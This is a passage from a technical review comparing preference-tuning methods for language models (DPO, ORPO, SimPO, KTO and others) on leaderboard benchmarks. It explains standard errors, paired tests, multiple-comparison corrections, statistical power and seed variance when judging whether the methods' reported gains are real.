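In the survey by Liu and colleagues, IFEval accounts for about half of the gap between the highest and lowest average scores when tuning starts from base models, and nearly all of it when tuning starts from chat models. With the Mistral base model, most of the remaining gap comes from MATH, where ORPO solved 13.5% of the problems and RRHF solved 1.7%. In the results of Xiao and colleagues, SimPER averages 3.0 percentage points higher than DPO when both start from the Mistral chat model, and 94% of that lead comes from IFEval.

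Leaving IFEval out of the average changes which method ranks first for every starting model except the Mistral base model, where ORPO ranks first either way. When training starts from the Mistral chat model, DPO has the highest average of the nine methods in the survey, but it drops to eighth when only the other five tests are counted, while SLiC-HF rises from sixth to first. SLiC-HF also rises from seventh to first when training starts from the Llama chat model.

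*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) compares KTO with a new method, PRO, on Mistral-7B tuned with UltraFeedback, and also reports a larger gap on IFEval than on GPQA. On IFEval, KTO scored 25.69% and the version of PRO trained on single labelled answers scored 30.13%, which correspond to 139 and 163 of the 541 prompts. On GPQA, KTO scored 33.04% and PRO 32.81%, which match 148 and 147 right answers to the 448 questions in GPQA's main set. The paper concludes that PRO does about as well as or better than the best competing method on every task, and that DPO lags on IFEval and mathematics.

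A method with a high average can also score below the baseline on individual tests. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) discusses results for UNA, a method that can learn from numerical ratings of answers. UNA's best version has the highest average on the six tests but scores 43.53% on BBH, against 44.11% for the baseline. The survey attributes the high average to ratings containing more information than simple preferences.

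Small design choices can also change IFEval scores substantially. When Xiao and colleagues removed the length adjustment from SimPER, the Mistral base model's IFEval score fell from 15.8% to 1.7%, while its GPQA score fell by less than 0.3 percentage points.

### Does the same method keep winning?

The survey by Liu and colleagues, which proposes no method of its own, finds a different best method for each of four starting checkpoints: ORPO, SLiC-HF, DPO and RRHF. ORPO leads by 3 percentage points when training starts from the Mistral base model but comes last when it starts from the Mistral chat model. RRHF comes last with both base models and first with the Llama chat model.

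Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed). For the nine methods in the survey, the correlation between their rankings on the two base models is 0.62, so a method that does well on one tends to do well on the other. The correlation is 0.02 between the two chat models and −0.87 between the base and chat versions of Llama, where the order is nearly reversed. On this evidence, a method's result on a base model is a poor guide to its result on a chat model, even one from the same family.

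Xiao and colleagues, who designed SimPER, report that it has the highest average for each of the four starting checkpoints, but the runner-up is different each time: KTO, CPO, SimPO and DPO.

The two papers share six methods as well as their starting checkpoints and preference datasets, so their rankings should be similar. They mostly aren't:

| Starting checkpoint | Best of the six shared methods, Liu and colleagues | Best of the six shared methods, Xiao and colleagues |
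|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | KTO | KTO |
| Llama base | SLiC-HF | CPO |
| Mistral chat | DPO | SimPO |
| Llama chat | CPO | DPO |

When training starts from the Llama base model, CPO ranks last of the six methods in one paper and first in the other. Pairwise comparisons are more consistent. The two papers' results match on whether SimPO beats DPO for three of the four starting checkpoints, and on whether KTO beats DPO for three of the four.

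Part of the disagreement comes from the tests in which the model writes an answer. On the four likelihood tests, the two papers' DPO scores differ by at most 2 percentage points. On IFEval, the Mistral chat model tuned with DPO scores 49.0% in the survey and 22.9% in the SimPER paper. On MATH, the Llama chat model tuned with DPO scores 25.8% and 8.2%, respectively. Differences in the prompt format and the marking program could produce these gaps, but neither paper's results can confirm this.

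Results from other groups don't settle the order either. In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, DPO beat SimPO and KTO by 0.9 percentage points each on IFEval. In the survey, SimPO and KTO beat DPO on the same test by about 6 percentage points when training started from the Llama base model. The six established methods in *Less Data, Better Alignment*, including DPO, were within 1.4 percentage points of one another, and only the paper's own method stood out.

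*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven losses on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B using UltraFeedback. It used the same learning rate for all losses on each model and reported standard errors. Four of its six tests (BBH, MATH, MuSR and MMLU-Pro) are also on the leaderboard. The BCE loss, which treats the winning and losing answers separately, had the highest average on Mistral and the lowest on Qwen.

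Mistral models trained with five of the seven losses scored almost the same, differing by at most 0.4 percentage points on BBH, MuSR and MMLU-Pro, and by at most 0.9 on MATH. This may be because training barely changed the models. Chen and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, and their learning rate for Mistral was about 300 times lower than the one they used for the same kind of training on a smaller model, Pythia-2.8B.

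The models trained with the other two losses, DPO and DDRO, scored 11.66% on MMLU-Pro and 29.12% on BBH, close to random guessing. When Chen and colleagues added their own technique, which rebalances how strongly training changes the two answers in a pair, both models recovered, and DPO's average rose by 12.2 percentage points. They conclude that the technique stabilises weak runs and has little effect on strong ones. Without the technique, the DDRO model solved none of the GSM8K problems, but the DPO model solved 37.6%, about as many as the five models that hadn't broken down. This makes DPO's original scores hard to explain, because a model that had broken down completely shouldn't be able to solve that many.

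More recent work has partly moved away from the leaderboard's version of these tests. *GAW-PO* (2026) compares DPO with six other published methods over three seeds, mostly using the settings recommended in each method's original paper. It includes BBH and GPQA but lets the model reason in writing before answering, so its scores can't be added to the tables above.

### Changing the data instead of the method

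Preference data can matter as much as the choice of loss. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained models with DPO on five public preference datasets, using the same training settings throughout. They started from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, both after SFT on the same data. One dataset is called ORPO, like the method, but they used DPO on it too. The table shows raw scores in percent, without error bars.

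| Preference data | Llama, average of six | Qwen, average of six | Llama, IFEval | Qwen, IFEval | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 37.15 | 45.77 | 72.45 | 68.06 | 12.08 | 36.21 |
| TuluDPO | 40.66 | 48.53 | 80.35 | 78.04 | 22.66 | 43.13 |
| ORPO dataset | 39.20 | 47.38 | 71.65 | 73.02 | 20.39 | 41.92 |
| UltraFeedback | 38.22 | 47.70 | 71.59 | 75.74 | 18.81 | 39.19 |
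| HelpSteer | 37.64 | 46.10 | 73.93 | 70.16 | 14.88 | 37.72 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 36.68 | 45.86 | 69.90 | 71.05 | 15.11 | 36.34 |

The averages differ by 4.0 percentage points across datasets for Llama and by 2.7 for Qwen, about the same as the median range of 3.3 across methods. Replacing UltraFeedback with TuluDPO added 2.4 percentage points for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen. The differences between datasets, like those between methods, are largest on IFEval and MATH and small on GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

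The datasets rank much more consistently across the two models than the methods do. TuluDPO comes first for both models, HelpSteer fourth and Code-Preference-Pairs fifth, while the ORPO dataset and UltraFeedback swap second and third place. The rank correlation between the models is 0.9, but five datasets and two models provide only limited evidence.

Djuhera and colleagues attribute TuluDPO's lead to its carefully selected examples, which cover many kinds of task. Mathematics makes up 17% of TuluDPO and 29% of the ORPO dataset, yet TuluDPO led to better MATH scores. They suggest that the number and quality of the mathematics examples may matter more than their share. The datasets differ in both size and content, so the experiment can't separate the effects of number and quality. The researchers also checked the pairs in each dataset with a reward model, which matched the recorded preference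 for only 70% to 80% of pairs in the four general datasets. They filtered all five datasets for quality to build a mixture 30% smaller than TuluDPO, and report that it beat TuluDPO on key benchmarks.

The choice of SFT data seems to matter less after DPO. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B separately on each of three SFT datasets, then applied the same DPO training to each resulting model. After SFT, the averages on the six tests were 37.47% with Tulu, 38.24% with SmolTalk and 38.40% with TuluTalk, the paper's own mixture. DPO raised them to 40.29%, 40.12% and 39.83%, reversing their order. The paper emphasises that TuluTalk keeps its lead after DPO on an overall average that also includes coding and the older leaderboard's tests.

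## How large must a difference be to exceed chance in the choice of questions?

If two models tuned from the same checkpoint get different marks on 10% of the questions, the gap between their scores must reach about 2.7 percentage points on IFEval, 2.3 on MuSR, 0.8 on BBH and 0.6 on MMLU-Pro before chance in the choice of questions becomes an unlikely explanation. With ten methods and six benchmarks, these thresholds rise by about 70% to account for the number of comparisons. They also depend on how often the models' marks differ, which a table of scores doesn't show.

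### Why a score has a standard error

A model would score slightly differently on IFEval if its 541 prompts were replaced with 541 others of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool. The score is an estimate of $p$, the share of the whole pool that the model would get right.

Each question gives a mark of 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so a single mark has variance $p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent marks divides the variance by $n$. The standard error is the square root of the result:

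$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The score falls within 1.96 standard errors of $p$ in about 95% of draws. Infinistruct, the 8-billion-parameter model from earlier sections, followed every instruction in 38.1% of IFEval's prompts. The standard error of that score is 2.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 34.0% to 42.2%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many prompts.

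| Benchmark | Infinistruct's raw score | Questions | Standard error, raw (pp) | Standard error, normalised (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict prompt level | 38.1% | 541 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| BBH | 50.4% | 5,761 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| MATH Level 5 | 8.2% | 1,324 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| GPQA | 32.9% | 1,192, with repeats | 1.4 to 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.8 |
| MuSR | 38.4% | 756 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 34.0% | 12,032 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

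Normalising multiplies the errors by the same factors as the scores (the last column ignores the cut at zero). The lower GPQA figures apply if all 1,192 questions are different. The higher ones apply if the three sets overlap fully and the model answers every copy of a question the same way, which leaves the equivalent of about 493 independent questions. The true figures lie in between, since the order of the options can differ between copies.

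The harness calculates standard errors along with the scores, so authors who copy only the scores into their tables leave out information they already have. In Infinistruct's results file on Hugging Face, the standard error for MMLU-Pro is 0.43 percentage points, in line with the formula. For the 193 prealgebra problems in MATH, it is 2.7 points on a score of 16.6%.

### The error of the six-test average

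The six tests use different questions, so their errors are independent and their variances add up:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{6}\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2 + \mathrm{SE}_2^2 + \dots + \mathrm{SE}_6^2}$$

For Infinistruct this is 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points for the raw average and 0.7 to 0.8 points for the normalised one. GPQA and MuSR account for about two thirds of the variance of the normalised average. MMLU-Pro has more than half of the questions but contributes only about 1% of that variance, so adding questions to it would barely make the average more precise.

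If two models answered separate sets of questions, the variance of the difference between their scores would be the sum of their variances. For two similar models, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single score, or about 0.8 percentage points for raw averages and 1.0 to 1.1 points for normalised ones. A lead would have to exceed 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points, or about 2 normalised points, to fall outside the 95% range. In the eleven published comparisons, the best method's median lead over DPO was 1.7 percentage points, right at that limit. However, models in a tuning study all answer the same questions, which allows a more precise comparison.

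### The paired comparison

When two models answer the same questions, many of their marks match, because both solve the easy questions and fail the hard ones. The difference between their scores depends only on the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

Let $u$ be the share of questions that only model A gets right and $v$ the share that only model B gets right. On each question, A's mark minus B's is 1 with probability $u$, −1 with probability $v$, and 0 otherwise. The mean of these differences is $u - v$, which is the gap between the scores. Their squares average $u + v$, so the variance is $u + v - (u-v)^2$, and

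$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{u + v - (u-v)^2}{n}}$$

When the gap is small, the squared term hardly matters, so the standard error depends almost entirely on the rate of disagreement, $u + v$. If two models disagree on 10% of IFEval's prompts, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.10/541}$, or about 1.4 percentage points. Treating the scores as independent would give 3.0 points for a model like Infinistruct.

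In this example the models disagree on 54 prompts. If they were equally good, each of these prompts would be like a coin toss. A lead of about one percentage point corresponds to a split of 30 to 24, and 54 tosses of a fair coin come out at least that uneven about half the time. To pass the usual 5% test, the better model must win about 35 to 19, a lead of 3.0 percentage points. (The formula gives 2.7, but the counts have to be whole numbers.)

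The 10% is an assumption. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. By that rule, two models that each score 38% on IFEval would disagree on about 24% of the prompts, and the standard error of their difference would be 2.1 percentage points. If their results were unrelated, they would disagree on 47%. Models that share a starting checkpoint should usually disagree less than Wang's typical pair, although a loss that changes the model a lot could still produce many disagreements.

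Wang describes two training runs that began from the same checkpoint and were tested on 500 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One run scored higher than the other throughout training. The difference was not significant in an unpaired test. In a paired test, which compares the runs task by task, it was 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each task's result over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

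That last step reduced what Wang calls prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same question across attempts. It is separate from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over several answers helps on IFEval and MATH if the model samples its text at random. It has no effect on the four likelihood tests, which involve no random sampling.

With 10% disagreement on all six tests, the standard error of the difference between two raw averages is about 0.4 percentage points, so a lead must be larger than 0.7 to 0.8 points to exceed chance. The median lead of 1.7 points would be well above that threshold. With disagreement at the level of Wang's rule, the threshold is 1.1 to 1.2 points, which the median lead still exceeds, at least if that was the only comparison planned.

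Readers can't calculate a paired error from total scores alone, but authors can use the answers to each question, which the harness can save. *evalci* (2026) introduces a free program that uses these per-question results to calculate confidence intervals and run significance tests.

### One published pair: PRO and KTO

In the comparison of PRO and KTO from the previous section, PRO led by 24 of IFEval's 541 prompts, or 4.4 percentage points. The paper's scores don't reveal how often the two models disagreed, so the table tries three possibilities:

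| Prompts with different marks | Only PRO right | Only KTO right | Standard error (pp) | 95% interval for PRO's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 (10%) | 39 | 15 | 1.3 | 1.8 to 7.1 |
| 108 (20%, near Wang's rule) | 66 | 42 | 1.9 | 0.7 to 8.2 |
| 218 (40%, unrelated results) | 121 | 97 | 2.7 | −0.9 to 9.8 |

PRO's lead over KTO is significant at the 5% level if the two models disagreed on no more than about 150 prompts, or 28% of the test. Disagreement that low seems likely because both began as the same Mistral-7B model, so PRO probably follows this kind of instruction better than KTO in this experiment. The size of the lead is far less certain. Even if the models disagreed on only 10% of prompts, the true lead could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 7 points.

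KTO's lead of one question on GPQA could not be significant at any rate of disagreement.

### Why the best of ten methods is often a false winner

A test at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of finding a significant difference between two equally good models. Suppose a paper compares ten new methods with DPO on six benchmarks, which makes 60 comparisons. If all ten were exactly as good as DPO, an average of three comparisons would still show a significant difference. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or 95%. Comparing the ten methods with one another as well would add 270 comparisons and, on average, 13 or 14 false differences.

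The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. This keeps the overall risk of a false result at or below 5%, because the chance of at least one false result is never greater than the sum of the separate chances. For 60 comparisons, the threshold for each test is 0.083%, which requires a gap of 3.34 standard errors instead of 1.96. For all 270 pairings of the ten methods, the required gap is 3.74 standard errors. The correction holds even if the comparisons are related, as they are when every method is compared with the same DPO model, but it can then be stricter than necessary.

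The next table assumes 10% disagreement throughout. The fourth column shows the expected gap between the best and worst of ten equally good methods. The last column shows the median gap between the best and worst methods in the eleven published comparisons. All figures are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Lead needed, one comparison | Lead needed, 60 comparisons | Expected range, ten equal methods | Median published range |
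|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 2.7 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 10.7 |
| BBH | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| GPQA | 1.8 to 2.8 | 3.1 to 4.8 | 2.0 to 3.1 | 2.0 |
| MuSR | 2.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

On GPQA, the published range is no larger than chance in the choice of questions would produce among equally good methods, and a typical range on MATH is about what chance would produce. The ranges on IFEval and MMLU-Pro are more than three times what chance would produce, so at least some of those models probably differ. Eight of the eleven comparisons had seven or nine methods rather than ten, which lowers the ranges expected from chance by at most 12%.

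Win counts across subtasks are also subject to chance. Xu and colleagues' robust models had at best 22 wins and 11 losses against DPO, and 33 flips of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. Three of the subtasks overlap, because they are GPQA's question sets.

*evalci* reanalysed a public comparison of many models and found that a third of the differences between models in neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction.

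Small differences can together be evidence if they consistently favor the same side. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train models on either a random half of a preference dataset or the half whose prompts produced the most variance in a reward model's preferences between answers. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, a Llama model scored 36.2% with the high-variance half and 34.9% with the random half. The paper puts its standard errors at 1% to 2%, so that gap alone is too small to rule out chance. But the high-variance half did better in all four combinations of model and dataset, which would happen by luck one time in 16. It also did better in all four on Arena-Hard. Together, these results are modest evidence, but stronger than any single gap.

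### How many questions would a one-point gain need?

A test can also miss a real gain. Its power is the chance that it detects a true difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. To reach that, the true gain $\delta$ has to be 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to pass the 5% test and another 0.84 so that unlucky draws of questions still pass four times in five. Solving for the number of questions gives

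$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(u + v - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

| Disagreement between the models | Questions for a 1 pp gain | For 2 pp | For 3 pp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 970 | 430 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 2,000 | 860 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 1,700 |
| Unpaired, scores near 38% | 37,000 | 9,300 | 4,200 |

If exactly one of two models is correct on 10% of questions, only MMLU-Pro has enough questions to reliably detect a gain of one percentage point. IFEval would need about 14 times its 541 prompts. The smallest gain it can reliably detect is 3.8 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for MuSR, 2.6 to 4.0 for GPQA, 2.4 for MATH and 1.2 for BBH.

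If a method really gains one percentage point on IFEval, the paired test has only about an 11% chance of detecting it. When it does, the measured gain will nearly always be at least 2.7 percentage points, because smaller gains aren't significant. Authors who report only significant gains will therefore overstate small effects, by a factor of about 2.7 or more in this case. The low power also means that a non-significant result doesn't show that two methods are equally good or that tuning did no harm.

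In an example with continuous scores, Miller calculates that detecting a gain of three percentage points requires 969 questions, and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. IFEval and MuSR have fewer than 1,000, as does GPQA if repeated questions are counted only once.

To get more information from the same questions, Miller also recommends scoring multiple-choice tests without written reasoning by the probability that the model gives to the right answer, instead of 1 or 0. A model that moves from 30% to 45% on the right letter gets credit for the change even if it still prefers a wrong one. In Miller's example, with two options and probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, this cuts the variance from 1/4 to 1/12 and the standard error by 42%. The harness already computes the probabilities for GPQA and MMLU-Pro, although someone would have to rescale them to add up to 1 over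 the listed letters. The new score would measure something slightly different, since it would reward confidence as well as correct choices.

### Does a fixed test have sampling error at all?

Every model on the leaderboard answers the same questions, so one could object that there is no sample. If ORPO solves 300 of IFEval's prompts and DPO solves 295, then ORPO did better on IFEval, regardless of the result of any statistical test.

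This is true of those 541 prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 summary of a report by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. The usual standard error is suitable for generalised accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy, where the only remaining uncertainty is whether the model would answer the same way again. In tests of 22 leading models, NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalised accuracy.

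The right error bar therefore depends on the claim. Wang accepts the narrower one for a driving test with published questions, where learners only have to know those questions, and for famous open problems that matter in themselves. A claim that a method improves instruction following extends beyond IFEval's 541 prompts, so the sampling error applies.

The imaginary pool is still an idealisation, because nobody drew the prompts at random. The prompts cover 25 types of instruction, so the standard error describes only how scores would vary on new prompts of those types. It also treats the two trained models as fixed, so it leaves out chance variation in training, which can be larger than the sampling error. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, put the sampling margin of a 1,000-question test at 3.4 percentage points, but repeating the same training with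 three seeds gave scores up to 7.7 points apart.

### When questions are related

The formula assumes that each question provides separate information. This assumption fails when questions share a source, such as a text or a template, because a model that answers one correctly is more likely to answer the others correctly. Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, which add a term for every pair of questions from the same source. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, it added about 10%.

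Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much a score varies with the choice of questions by drawing many tests of 100 school mathematics problems and scoring the same small Qwen model on each. Problems from the same template are variants of each other. When all 100 problems came from different templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the model's true score only 51% of the time.

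A standard approximation for this increase is $\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$, where $m$ is the number of questions per source and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on questions from the same source. The effect of sharing a source can vary widely between tests. The correlation was 0.74 for the mathematics templates but only about 0.03 for software tasks from the same project in SWE-bench.

GPQA's repeated questions are the clearest case on the leaderboard. BBH is harder to judge because its questions come in 24 groups, or subtasks, with very different scores. Qiu explains that such groups add error only if a new version of the test would contain different groups. The standard error of 0.7 percentage points is therefore enough for a claim about these 24 kinds of puzzle, but a claim about reasoning in general must also allow for the small sample of subtasks. If a method's gain over DPO varied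 across subtasks with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, that variation alone would give the average gain a standard error of 1.0 percentage points.

IFEval's instruction-level score counts 834 instructions, but several may belong to one prompt and depend on the same answer, so they aren't 834 independent questions. The prompt-level score avoids this form of dependence.

### When the usual formula fails

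Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to the method that Miller recommends. That method relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent marks follows a bell curve, the source of the figure 1.96. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and checked how often the intervals contained the true score. Even with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain it 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, a common alternative that resamples the observed marks, also produced intervals that were too narrow.

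The usual formula fails most visibly for scores near 0 or 100%. Two Gemma-2 models scored exactly 0 on MATH under the old marking program, and the formula gives them a standard error of 0, as if their true scores were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one instead. For no correct answers out of 1,324, the Wilson interval is 0 to 0.3%. For Infinistruct's 5 correct answers out of 280 in intermediate algebra, it is 0.8% to 4.1%, while the usual formula gives 0.2% to 3.3%.

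Bowyer and colleagues agree that the usual formula works with thousands of questions, so their criticism hardly affects the totals for BBH and MMLU-Pro. It matters more for subtasks. Hugging Face describes BBH's tasks as having "sufficient sample sizes for statistical significance", but most have only 250 questions, and a score near 50% on one of them has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. If exactly one of two models is right on 10% of those questions, the same model must be right on at least 18 of those 25 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

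Paired comparisons with few disagreements need similar care even on a large test. If two models disagree on only 12 of MATH's 1,324 problems, the comparison rests on those 12 results, and the bell curve is a rough approximation. Authors can instead calculate the exact coin-toss probability of the split with one line of code. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing. It can also give the probability that one model is better than the other, which is closer to what most readers want to know than whether a gap passed a 5% test.

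## How much do scores move when the training is repeated or retuned?

When researchers repeated a training run with a different random seed, the standard deviation of the scores ranged from 0.2 to about 5 percentage points, depending on the model, the test and the method. To reliably detect a true difference of one percentage point, a study needs about 9 runs per method if the standard deviation is 0.7 points, and 64 if it is 2 points. Many preference-tuning papers use only one run per method. Researchers can also create a lead of a point or more by tuning their own method's settings more thoroughly than the baseline's, and part of that lead will remain however many times they repeat the runs.

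### What a seed changes

The main random choice in preference tuning is the order of the training pairs. Each update starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so two runs that use the same pairs in a different order end with different weights. Many researchers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Some of these matrices start with random values, so a new seed also changes the starting point.

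The error bars in the previous section are calculated from the answers of a single training run, so they don't measure how much scores would change if the training were repeated.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos, whose three training runs differed only in the seed, were teaching a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek, using SFT with LoRA. The three resulting models differed in more than their overall scores:

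| Seed | Overall score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

They estimated that the training noise was about twice the sampling error, and the extra runs invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. Most of the spread came from one bad run, in which the model often left out the requested final line and did much worse at logic. In another case, changing the seed made a model more inclined to answer "unknown", which cut the share of true statements it recognised as true from 84.7% to 17.3%. A similar shift could also move scores on BBH's yes-or-no puzzles without any change in reasoning.

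The estimate of the noise is very uncertain because it comes from only three scores. Their standard deviation is 4.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The model is also far larger than those in a typical tuning study, and it was trained with SFT rather than preference tuning.

The seed can also affect scores during testing if the model picks its words at random. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine already trained models 20 times each on mathematics problems. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points, with the largest on tests of only 30 or 40 problems. When they retested small models that other groups had improved with reinforcement learning, many of the published gains fell within this variation. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small. Always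 choosing the most probable word removes this variation, apart from rounding effects, but not the differences between training runs.

### Twenty versions of DPO, five runs each

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared tuning methods in about 240 training runs, all using the OXRL framework and models from the Qwen 2.5 family. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers to GSM8K's training problems, and the main evaluation used its 1,319 test problems.

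In the largest experiment, Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 other losses, using five seeds for each. The table shows a selection of the results. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the method were exactly as good as DPO.

| Method | Mean score | Standard deviation (pp) | Difference from DPO (pp) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
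| DPOP | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5% | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | | |
| BetaDPO | 45.8% | 4.3 | −4.0 | 0.11 |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

After a Bonferroni correction for 19 comparisons, a result needed a p-value below 0.0026 to be significant. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was worse. Li concludes that changing the loss brings negligible gains, of about one percentage point, and advises practitioners to use plain DPO.

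The spread between runs is too large to come from random errors on individual questions. Even if two runs of the same method got unrelated sets of problems right, the standard deviation of the score would be at most 1.4 percentage points on a test of this length, but 13 of the 20 methods had a standard deviation above 2 points. Some runs must have been better or worse on many problems at once, perhaps because they differed in how reliably they wrote answers in the required format.

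### Could five runs have found a winner?

If each method's scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two means of $n$ runs has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. With $\sigma = 2$ and five runs, this is 1.3 percentage points. Five runs give only a rough estimate of $\sigma$, so a gap must reach 2.3 standard errors, or 2.9 points, to be significant in an uncorrected 5% test. For an 80% chance of reaching significance, the true gap has to be about 4.0 points, or 4.6 with DPO's standard deviation. With the Bonferroni correction, it has to be about 7 points.

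Five runs per method are too few to support Li's claim of 80% power to detect a gap of one percentage point, which Li treats as 0.8 standard deviations. Detecting a gap of 0.8 standard deviations with that power takes 26 runs per method, and five runs would detect it only 20% of the time. For DPO, the gap is also smaller than Li assumes. DPO's standard deviation is 2.3, so one percentage point is 0.44 standard deviations, which five runs would detect about 10% of the time.

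ORPO's lead is therefore uncertain. Its 95% interval is 1.3 to 6.9 percentage points when taken alone, but about −2 to 10 with the correction, so the true gain could be zero or very large.

There are signs that the methods differ. Four of the 19 comparisons had a p-value below 0.05, two favouring DPO and two favouring the other method, while chance would produce about one. Even without SimPO and AlphaPO, the means range over 8 percentage points, and equally good methods would be expected to range over less than 4. The experiment rules out a very large improvement over DPO from most of these losses, at least with these settings, but it can't show that their effect is as small as one point.

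### Runs that should have been identical

Li discovered after the main experiments that the seed had not been changing the order of the data. DistributedSampler, the PyTorch component that shuffles the training examples, has its own seed, which is 0 unless the programmer sets it, and OXRL never did. Three DPO runs with different seeds had all scored exactly 51.18%. Li fixed the code and trained five methods again at 1.5 billion parameters, with three seeds each:

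| Method | Score before the fix | Three runs after the fix | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7% | 53.9%, 55.2%, 54.0% | 54.4% |
| IPO | 52.4% | 52.5%, 52.2%, 52.0% | 52.2% |
| KTO | 51.7% | 51.3%, 53.2%, 48.9% | 51.2% |
| DPO | 51.2% | 49.6%, 49.4%, 48.2% | 49.1% |
| SimPO | 43.4% | 36.9%, 38.1%, 41.1% | 38.7% |

The ranking stayed the same, but the original scores of DPO and SimPO were higher than any of their new ones. DPO trailed IPO by 1.2 percentage points in the original runs and by 3.2 in the new ones. Every new IPO run also beat every new DPO run, which would happen by luck one time in 20 if the methods were equal. IPO also led DPO in the larger experiment, so it may be the better method for this task.

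Twelve of the 20 methods in the larger experiment ended training with exactly the same loss for all five seeds, which Li attributes to the same bug. If the five models were identical, their scores should have been nearly identical too. Yet every method's scores varied, with a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points or more for at least one of those twelve, and the fix doesn't explain why.

Rounding during evaluation is an unlikely cause. Yuan and colleagues measured a rounding effect of about 0.9 percentage points on a shorter test, and Li's three DPO runs agreed to the last digit. The losses and scores may come from different sets of runs, but Li gives no explanation. If twelve of the methods had only one distinct training run each, their error bars contain no training variance and the p-values are misleading.

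### The settings behind SimPO's low score

Li didn't tune the 20 methods individually and describes the settings as each method's published defaults. That doesn't seem to be true for SimPO, which Li trained with $\beta = 0.1$ for three epochs (passes through the data). Lu, Li and colleagues had already reported in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) that this combination makes SimPO collapse, and had returned to the original $\beta$ of 2.5.

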